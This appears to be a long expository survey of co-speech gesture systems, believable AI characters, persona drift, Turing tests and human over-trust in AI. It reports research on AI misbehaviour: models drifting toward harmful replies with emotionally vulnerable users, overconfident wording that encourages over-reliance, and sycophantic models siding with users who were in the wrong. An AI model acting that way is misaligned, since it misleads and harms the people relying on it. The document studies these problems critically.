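The sound of a voice contains a lot of information about beat gestures, which tend to follow the rhythm and stress of speech. It contains much less about what an iconic gesture depicts, such as the shape of a room. To produce meaningful iconic gestures, a system therefore also needs the words and enough examples of rare gestures.

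An agent in conversation has to start moving before it has heard the whole sentence, while an animator can give the program the full sentence in advance. *LiveGesture Streamable Co-Speech Gesture Generation Model* (2026) presents a system that uses only the sound so far. Generating gestures through repeated denoising also takes time, and *SocialHumanoid* (2026) reduces the denoising to a single step for a humanoid robot. A robot also has physical limits, since a gesture that looks good on screen may make it hit the table or tip over.

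### Looking human and fitting the words

The GENEA Challenges, which began in 2020, compare gesture systems by having large numbers of people watch and rate the results. The first challenge exposed a problem with simply asking viewers whether the gestures suited the speech. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems that ignored the speech still earned fairly high marks on this question. Smooth movement looked appropriate whatever the character was saying. Viewers had been told to disregard how human the movement looked, but their ratings of human-likeness and appropriateness still had a correlation of more than 0.5.

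Later challenges tested the two qualities separately. To measure fit, the organisers showed viewers a movement made for the speech and another made by the same system for different speech, and asked which fitted the speech better. A system that ignores the speech scores 50%, however good its movements look. In *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022), the best synthetic movement looked at least as human as recordings of real people, but synthetic gestures fitted the speech much less well than the recorded ones. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) added a measure of how well a character's movements suited the behaviour of its conversation partner.

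Nagy and colleagues made the method stricter. Their viewers judged realism with the sound off. To judge how well movement fit speech, they watched the same movement twice, once with its own speech and once with other speech in the same voice, so that differences in movement couldn't influence them. The researchers collected more than 16,000 votes from over 600 people. The percentages in the middle column below are calculated from the published Elo ratings.

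| Source of the movement | Preferred to a real person's movement, sound off | Matched to the right speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | – | 74% |
| ConvoFusion | 46% | about 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | 44% | about 50% |
| HoloGest | 43% | 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 41% | 57% |
| AMUSE | 14% | about 50% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 8% | 60% |

ConvoFusion's movements looked almost as human as the recordings, but they fitted the speech no better than they fitted a random sentence. DiffuseStyleGesture looked the least human of the six systems, yet tied for the best fit. Five of the six were originally reported to match speech nearly as well as people do, or better. In this test, even the best two scored only about 40% of the way from chance to the human score. The same doubt applies to more recent claims. Fifteen people rated LiveGesture's movements highest for synchrony with the speech, but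 the study asked them to rate synchrony directly.

The human score of 74% also shows how loosely gestures fit speech. A beat can suit many sentences with a similar rhythm, so a system that produces good beats may score too low on this kind of test. Nagy and colleagues also didn't choose clips in which the speaker had an obvious reason to make an iconic gesture.

Their conclusion that realism is nearly solved on this dataset looks less secure than their finding about fit. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026), viewers rated real movement as much more human-like than the output of three other systems on 15 sequences from the same dataset. The systems' ranking again changed between clips with and without sound. Automatic scores can't settle the question, because they agreed poorly with people's ratings in the 2022 challenge.

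### Reading the user's gestures

An assistant can also use gestures to understand people. In 1980 Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described "Put-That-There", a system whose user sat in front of a wall-sized screen, wearing a position sensor on his wrist. To move a coloured shape, he could point at it and say "Put that", then point somewhere else and say "there". The program needed both the words and the pointing to understand the command. The speech recogniser picked out "that" and "there", and the program replaced each with whatever he was pointing at when he said it.

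Two unreliable signals can also correct each other. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for a cup. From the direction of her arm, the robot gives the bowl a probability of 50%, the cup 40% and the plate 10%. Its speech recogniser is unsure of the word, but the sound is eight times as likely if she said "cup" as if she said either of the others. Multiplying the two gives

$$P(\text{cup}) = \frac{0.4 \times 8}{0.4 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1} = 84\%$$

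so the robot picks the cup, although the pointing alone favoured the bowl.

Sharon Oviatt tested this in 1999 with more than 2,000 commands that combined speech with pen input. Speech recognition alone did far worse for people with foreign accents than for native speakers. When the system combined both inputs, the difference between the groups disappeared. Oviatt also warned designers not to assume from Bolt's example that people always speak and point at the same moment. In her studies, people often used the pen before speaking, so a program that matches each word to the position of the hand at that instant will make mistakes.

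Current multimodal models can process camera images and speech together, without a separate program to combine them. They no longer need a wrist sensor, but they have to estimate from an image where someone is pointing. An error of 10 degrees moves the estimated target by about half a metre at a distance of three metres. The line of the arm can mislead them because people usually point by lining up a fingertip with the target by eye. Oliver Herbort and Wilfried Kunde showed in 2016 that even human observers misjudge pointing for this reason. A model that examines one video frame a second may also miss a quick gesture.

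Gaze is easier to measure in a headset. Apple's Vision Pro tracks the wearer's eyes with cameras. People look at many things they don't want to select, so the wearer pinches her fingers together to select what she is looking at. Robots can use gaze to judge whom a person is addressing. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (2026) combines sound and video for turn-taking with a social robot.

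The most fluent voice assistants can't always process live video. GPT-Live couldn't when it launched, so ChatGPT users who wanted to show the assistant something through their phone's camera had to go back to an older voice mode.

### Accents, stutters and other customs

Speech systems work less well for people who are under-represented in their training recordings. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with American speakers. The recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognition has improved much since then, but a system with a low average error rate can still be much less accurate for some groups of speakers.

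People who stutter have trouble with turn detection as well as transcription, because a detector may treat a blocked word as the end of the request. In a 2023 study by Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple, people who stutter said that voice assistants often cut them off. Changes to the detector and the recogniser reduced these cut-offs by 79% and lowered the share of wrong words from 25.4% to 9.9%. Full-duplex models might also help hesitant speakers. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-learning company, found GPT-Live interrupted its learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. That result may not apply to people who stutter, because they pause for different reasons than learners do.

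How quickly people reply differs between languages. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) measured response times to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, and the averages ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, so a delay that sounds normal in Danish may sound like hesitation in Japanese. All of Jiang and colleagues' recordings are in English. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts Full-Duplex-Bench to French, predicts that pause handling will transfer fairly well between languages, but that listener signals and the handling of interruptions will not, because they require the model to understand what the user said. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live has a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages.

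Gestures also vary across cultures. Kensy Cooperrider and colleagues (2018) gave the same task to American students and to Yupno speakers in Papua New Guinea. The two groups pointed about equally often, but the students always used an index finger, while the Yupno speakers used the nose or head more often than the hand. A robot trained to look for outstretched fingers would miss more than half of the Yupno speakers' pointing.

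## How a character stays believable, and how that is measured

A character that speaks and gestures well can still stop being believable over an hour or a week. If Morris, who hates early meetings and the office printer, cheerfully proposes a 7 a.m. meeting beside the printer, his colleagues start to see him as a piece of software. The Oz group prevented this by writing each character's behaviour by hand. Language models remove much of that work but make it harder to keep a character consistent.

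### What Loyall asked of a character

Loyall took his requirements for believability from actors, animators and playwrights, and from his group's own attempts to build interactive characters. He then designed Hap, a programming language for writing characters that could meet those requirements.

| Requirement | What the character must do | What Hap provided |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Show individual details in everything, even its walk | A language for writing behaviour specific to one character |
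| Emotion | React visibly, in its own way | Neal Reilly's Em program |
| Self-motivation | Act without a prompt from outside | Goals that need no trigger |
| Change | Develop, in ways that suit it | Nothing built in |
| Social relationships | Treat particular others in particular ways | Liking and disliking, through Em |
| Consistency | Express the same thing with face, body, voice and words | Nothing built in |
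| Appearance of goals | Seem to be trying to do something | Explicit goals in the program |

The last row comes from a longer group of abilities that human actors have without trying, such as doing two things at once.

A believable character has to change, but one that learns freely might turn into a different character. The Oz group's simulated cat, Lyotard, could come to like or dislike a person depending on how that person treated it. The group kept Lyotard in character by deciding beforehand how it would show either feeling.

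### How Hap produced Wolf

A goal in Hap is only a name, such as "stop the fight". The author gives it meaning by writing one or more behaviours for it. Each behaviour lists smaller goals and physical actions, and can include conditions for when the character will choose it. Loyall asks what this character would do, whereas most designers of such programs would ask which behaviour is most likely to end the fight. A mother modelled on the sitcom character Roseanne yells because the fighting children are hers, even if yelling never works.

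As the program runs, it repeatedly picks the most urgent goal, chooses a behaviour whose conditions are met and carries out its steps. If the behaviour fails, the program tries another. It works on less urgent goals during pauses in the most urgent one, unless the goals need the same part of the body or the author has marked them as incompatible.

Loyall's most detailed example is Wolf, an aggressive show-off. He is a Woggle, an egg-shaped creature with eyes that can jump, turn, squash and stretch. He shares a small animated world with timid Shrimp, protective Bear and a fourth Woggle that a visitor controls with a mouse. To start a game of follow-the-leader, Wolf goes up to another Woggle, stretches and squashes in greeting, and jumps away. While leading, he looks back at his follower from time to time. After each check he waits

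$$1 + 9 \times \frac{\text{aggression towards the follower}}{10} \ \text{seconds}$$

before the next one. He therefore checks again after one second if he bears the follower no ill will, but after ten if he is as hostile as he can be, by which time the follower may be far behind.

Appraisal rules like Bea's produce Wolf's emotions, and further rules determine which of them he shows. His aggression equals his anger or one less than his fear, whichever is larger. His alarm equals his fear if his fear is above 7, and his fear minus 2 otherwise. The program then leaves the stronger of aggression and alarm unchanged and cuts the other by two-thirds.

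| | Fear 6, anger 2 | Fear 8, anger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression and alarm before the cut | 5 and 4 | 7 and 8 |
| Aggression and alarm shown | 5 and 1.3 | 2.3 and 8 |

Wolf runs away only if his alarm is above 3, so in the first case he stays and blusters, and in the second he flees. He carries out a threat only if his anger is above 3, so the blustering Wolf may march up to another Woggle and then back down. He never shows aggression towards Bear, who is much larger, and directs it at Shrimp instead.

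Five people wrote the Woggles' behaviours in six weeks. The Boston Computer Museum exhibited them for about a year, and its staff guessed that 30,000 visitors tried them. Visitors who understood the exhibit usually played for five to ten minutes, while others saw only bouncing balls and left. These figures are weak evidence of believability, since people also spend ten minutes with an enjoyable toy. Loyall thought that judging a believable agent was as subjective as reviewing an actor.

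### Memory in Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues replaced most of the hand-written behaviour with a language model. Their 25 characters lived in Smallville, a town drawn like a video game, and each began as a single paragraph of description. The software repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 what each character would do next. The model could take in only a limited amount of text and kept no record between requests, so the software had to choose which earlier information to include in each one.

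It kept a "memory stream" for each character, a dated list in plain sentences of what the character had seen and done. Before each decision, it gave every memory a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency was $0.995^h$, where $h$ was the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rated the importance of each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measured how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The software scaled each of the three parts from 0 to 1 and gave the model as many of the top-scoring memories as would fit.

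Suppose Bea the baker runs on this system, and the player who ruined her contest loaf comes in and asks for a bun.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player bought a bun (2 hours ago) | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.19 |
| The player ruined the loaf (100 hours ago) | 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.11 |

If there is room for only one memory, Bea will ask how he liked the first bun. Without the recency term, the memory of the loaf would score higher, 1.5 to 1.2. Each retrieval also restarts the recency clock, so a grudge that keeps coming up stays easy to retrieve. If the software had retrieved the memory of the loaf yesterday, it would score 2.39 and be chosen over the bun.

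The example leaves out a step in which the real system rescaled each part of the score, so that the lowest value among the character's memories became 0 and the highest became 1. If the loaf were the least recent memory in the stream, its recency would fall from 0.61 to 0, and the gap between the two scores would grow from less than 0.1 to almost 0.7.

### Reflection and planning

A believable character needs to draw conclusions from its memories as well as store them. When the researchers asked Klaus, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, a version without such conclusions chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but barely knew. The full system also wrote reflections, which are conclusions stored as new memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, about two or three times a day, the software gave the model the latest 100 memories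 and asked for three questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and had the model draw conclusions from them. With these reflections, Klaus could work out that he and Maria both cared about research, and he chose her.

Planning kept the characters from repeating themselves. When the software asked the model at each moment what Klaus should do, the model had him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00. The software therefore had the model outline each day in five to eight parts, then divide those into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. A character could change the plan in response to events.

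### Rating the residents

To test the characters, the researchers interviewed them after two simulated days, asking, for example, who was running for mayor and what they would do if their breakfast was burning. One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life, with access to its memories, then ranked five sets of answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players.

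| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| No reflection | 26.9 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| People hired online to write as the character | 23.0 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. The hired people were meant only as a basic standard, and four of them wrote such poor answers that others had to replace them, so the result doesn't show that the system outperformed good writers. *Generative Agents* describes the gap between the top and bottom rows as eight standard deviations. But a standard deviation in TrueSkill expresses uncertainty about a score, and that uncertainty shrinks as more rankings come in, so this figure is a poor measure of how different the answers seemed to people.

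The evaluators were judging answers from fictional characters, which a system can make believable without predicting what any real person will do. Interviews also test what characters say more than what they do. In the simulation itself, Isabella, who ran the café, invited people to a Valentine's Day party, and the news reached 12 other characters. Five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. (Party hosts will find this realistic.)

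Other lapses came from the language model. Yuriko said her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended the conversation by telling him it had been good talking to him as always. The researchers suspected that post-training had made the agents too polite and cooperative.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and current models can take in far more text at once, but the memory design is still in use. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still score memories this way, and the notes coding assistants keep for themselves follow the same principle of an agent managing its own memory. The simulated hosts and guests in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also retrieve memories by a weighted score that includes importance.

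### Where an assistant's persona comes from

An assistant gets its default character in post-training. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had Claude write messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, answer them in several ways and rank the answers by how well they fitted the trait. It then used the rankings in training. Written instructions can add a name and a manner. Many products also store notes from earlier conversations and give the model some of them when a new conversation starts. Those notes are mostly about the user, so an assistant may remember the name of a user's daughter but have no record of the opinion it gave the user last week.

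The persona can fade as a conversation gets longer, which researchers call persona drift. The model bases each reply on its instructions and all the text after them, and that text grows while the instructions stay the same length. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) had chatbots with assigned instructions talk to each other, and found that Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. They linked the drift to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. The instructions received a smaller share of attention as the conversation grew.

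Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) measured drift in simulated patients, students and chat partners. They checked whether each line fitted the character's description, whether it contradicted earlier lines, and whether the character kept giving the same answers about itself. Training models to do well on these checks reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. But a character that never develops could also score high on consistency, and it would fail Loyall's requirement that characters change.

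An assistant can drift from its default character even when nobody has asked it to play another. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of three openly available models as they played 275 roles, and found a direction that separated the usual helpful assistant from more theatrical characters. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end, but they moved away from it when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. People in distress may therefore be the most likely to encounter a drifting assistant. The further the models moved, the more likely they were to behave strangely or harmfully. Keeping the activations within their normal range along that direction made the models more stable.

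In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let characters rewrite their own personas. They placed 25 characters, from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world with little water. Each had a fixed original profile and a copy that it could edit when it reflected. Over nine runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the characters added 111 moral rules to their editable copies. Of these, 27 were about not deceiving themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

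Ng and colleagues list possible causes for this other than moral growth under hardship. The software showed each character its old and new profiles side by side, which may have suggested that it ought to have changed, and post-training may have produced the high-minded language. How often characters reflected also mattered. In a separate 40-step test, five characters revised their profiles when little important experience was needed to trigger reflection, but only one did when more than three times as much was needed. A changed profile also doesn't show that a character behaves differently. In one run, a character called Hale revised his identity five times without completing any trades.

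### Whether characters do what they say

Other studies have directly compared what models say with what they do. Amogh Mannekote and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people with various characteristics would act in a game that involves trusting a partner with money, then had the same models play the game as those people. The models' predictions often did not match how they played. Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model a persona changed its answers to personality questionnaires in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour in tasks.

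These tests catch failures that an interview would miss. For example, a model told to be reckless may describe itself as a daredevil and then choose the safe option every time. But the tests check only whether a character's actions match its words, not whether it understands other people. A character who says he trusts nobody and then keeps all his money passes, even if he has completely misjudged a partner who would have paid him back.

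### Passing for a person

A Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether people can tell a machine from a human by conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent one in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time.

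| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

In a Turing test, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over the real person, almost three times out of four when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it was told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but was given no persona, it usually lost, so its success was partly the work of whoever wrote the persona.

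The persona was also convenient because people don't expect long or well-informed answers from a shy young stranger, just as Weizenbaum's patients didn't expect a psychiatrist to know about boats. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at a contest by posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. To pass, a program needs some idea of what strangers find normal in a chat, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular interrogator will ask or do next, because a reply like "idk lol" will do for most questions. The judges are also fallible, as ELIZA's 23% shows. In an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, some judges decided that ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI, so it must be an uncooperative person.

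Giving judges more time may change the outcome. In another 2025 test, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit. All but one participant correctly identified the machine. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference was due to time.

Even when a model fools somebody for five minutes, software can detect differences from human writing that people overlook. Later in 2025, Nicolò Pagan and colleagues had nine openly available models write social media replies and trained a classifier to tell them from real ones. The models' replies remained clearly distinguishable, especially in emotional tone, even after adjustments to make them more human. Assistants' replies were easier to detect than those of the base models they came from, which fits Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models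 worse at predicting people.

### The uncanny valley

Making a character more human-like doesn't always make it more appealing. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured that robots become more appealing as they become more human-like, but suddenly seem eerie when they are almost human. He called this drop in appeal the uncanny valley. His essay reported no experiments.

Some of the best evidence for the uncanny valley comes from Maya Mathur and David Reichling (2016), who had people rate the faces of 80 real robots. Ratings of likeability rose with human-likeness, fell as the faces came close to human, then rose again for the most human ones. The amount of money people entrusted to the robots in a game followed a similar but weaker pattern. Other studies have been less consistent. Jari Kätsyri and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and found little support for the idea that anything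 almost human is unpleasant. They found better support for a narrower explanation, that people dislike mismatches, such as realistic skin around enormous eyes. This is close to Loyall's requirement of consistency. It would also explain why people don't mind Woggles, whose simple egg-shaped bodies don't lead them to expect human skin.

Behaviour may be unsettling too. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2012) found that people were more disturbed by a machine that seemed able to feel than by one that seemed able only to act. In an experiment by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler (2017), all participants watched the same emotional conversation between two virtual characters. Those who believed the characters were autonomous AIs found it eerier than those who believed people controlled the characters. Both studies predate today's conversational assistants, and people who use them regularly may no longer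 find such machines strange.

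## Why people over-trust human-like systems

How much people like a system is a poor predictor of how much they will rely on it. People can find a machine unsettling and still follow its instructions, or enjoy a character's company and ignore its advice.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the act of using the agent. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. A clerk may use a program's answer despite distrusting it, because checking would take all afternoon.

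Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People over-trust a system when they trust it more than its abilities justify, and distrust it when they trust it less. Lee and See give real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

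A person can have the right amount of trust overall and still trust the wrong answers. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and she is 80% confident in every answer. Her trust is well calibrated on average, but it doesn't help her identify the 20% of answers that are wrong. Her trust has no "resolution", Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability.

### Counting the mistakes

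Suppose a person can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly by herself, a system can answer 80, and their errors are independent.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

If she always follows the system, she scores 80. She gives up 14 correct answers and gains 24. If she could always tell whether she or the system was right, she would score 94, missing only the 6 questions that both get wrong.

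Her over-reliance rate, $o$, is the share of the 14 cases in which she drops her correct answer for the system's wrong one. Her under-reliance rate, $u$, is the share of the 24 cases in which she keeps her wrong answer although the system is right. Her score is

$$94 - 14\,o - 24\,u$$

With an over-reliance rate of 50% and an under-reliance rate of 25%, she scores 81, only one more than if she had always followed the system. If a general warning about AI led her to toss a coin whenever she disagreed with the system, both rates would be 50% and she would score 75. Frequently following a system therefore doesn't prove over-trust, and it may be the best policy for someone who can't tell the system's good answers from its bad ones.

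The ceiling of 94 is optimistic, because questions that are hard for her are often hard for the system too. If the system made mistakes only on questions she also gets wrong, she could never do better than its score of 80.

### The evacuation robot

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran the best-known experiment on over-trust in a robot, described in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Forty-two volunteers, most of them students, followed a brightly coloured machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

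While the volunteers were behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it get lost. The other volunteers were in smaller trials that tested different failures. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

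The samples are small, and even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot they have seen fail, the true share who would refuse could be as high as about 20%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the study. Going to the back exit was also not clearly a mistake, since a visitor might reasonably assume that whoever installed an emergency robot knew the building.

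In the team's earlier virtual simulations, people didn't follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people rely on a robot more, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. But a real corridor differs from a simulation in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference was due to danger.

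Explanations can also increase reliance, which helps only if the system is right. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty et al., 2020) found that people in a later simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself when its directions differed from the crowd's movement.

The Georgia Tech robot hardly resembled a person, so people can evidently rely too much on a machine that isn't human-like. Researchers vary particular features to measure what human-likeness adds.

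### What people think a model knows

A language model's internal probabilities can contain useful information about its reliability that its wording doesn't convey. For a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option a probability, and the probability of the option it selects can serve as its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

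The table shows the chance that a correct answer received more confidence than an incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues included more questions on which the models had low confidence than an ordinary sample would contain, so the models got only 50% to 55% right, and anyone who expected normal performance would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling good answers from bad.

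A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Participants were more confident in longer answers, but no better at telling which were correct. People may take a long answer as a sign of more knowledge or effort, but a language model can justify a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one.

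The certainty expressed in an answer strongly affected participants' confidence in it. They were less confident when the answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it expressed certainty. When the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because a person who knows the model is probably wrong may still not know the right answer.

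These participants also had good reason to follow the models. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) isolated the effect of wording more fully. Participants saw a geography question, such as one about the capital of Malawi, and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. They never saw the answer itself, so its content couldn't influence their choice. In every language tested, people relied more on strong expressions of certainty than on moderate or weak ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people also treat a plain statement much like a confident one, so a model can encourage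 over-reliance just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

Post-training may lead models to do this. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training on people's preferences pushes models towards confident wording, probably because raters find it more helpful. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models newer than those Steyvers tested were still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, where users are probably least able to check the answers.

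Showing a model's uncertainty can also backfire. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), displaying uncertainty about individual words made people agree with the model more, without making them better at finding its errors. Displaying uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer led people to do fewer web searches and click fewer links. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

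### First-person speech, voices and faces

A system that says "I" sounds more like a person, but people don't always rely on it more. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, which may be because people take doubt more seriously when it is expressed in the first person.

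In another 2024 experiment, Michelle Cohn and colleagues gave 2,165 American participants answers from a system that called itself either "I" or "the system". The answers came as text alone or as text with speech. Participants rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate when speech was added. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings, but only in one of the contexts tested. The study did not measure whether people acted on the information, so it is better evidence about trust than about reliance.

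Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave participants advice from a plain computer, an animated character or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more human-like. This could be dangerous in a system that gets worse over time, since its users would take longer to notice or react. But the experiments changed the advisers' behaviour as well as their appearance, so they don't show the effect of appearance alone.

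*Rel-A.I.* (2024) found that adding even a simple greeting to an answer made the system seem warmer and more competent, and made people rely on it more. A greeting doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct, and training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

### Human-like design in ten countries

Commercial chatbots combine many of these features. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination on people outside the usual Western samples. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. But when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned the flow of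 the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The question about consciousness may therefore have prompted an idea that most of them wouldn't have brought up.

The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of the chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a picture of a person, informal language and varied reply times. It also expressed warmth and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot picture, a steady pace and a factual tone. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

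The human-like version scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, and people sent it more messages. But they didn't entrust it with more points in a trust game with real incentives, and the study was large enough to rule out all but small differences. Participants also didn't think the human-like version was more intelligent or competent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest is why trust didn't rise. Their explanation fits the greeting experiment, in which both perceived competence and reliance rose.

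Some countries differed from the overall average. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot and were more inclined to see it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the human-like name, picture and manner of writing but without the added warmth. These results are tentative because the study made 108 comparisons, across six outcomes, three human-like versions and six countries, and about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Each version also had only about 100 participants per country.

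The study is good evidence that a more human-like chatbot doesn't automatically gain people's trust, but weaker evidence that such a chatbot is harmless. Giving points to a chatbot in a game is different from accepting its medical advice, and a few minutes of small talk about food give people little reason to depend on it.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Sycophancy poses a different problem, because users may want the agreement that makes the advice bad. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models still took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

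Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, described in their 2025 preprint. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", or as the opposite.

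The table shows how ratings differed between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. The first column comes from one of the experiments with imagined disputes.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
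| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

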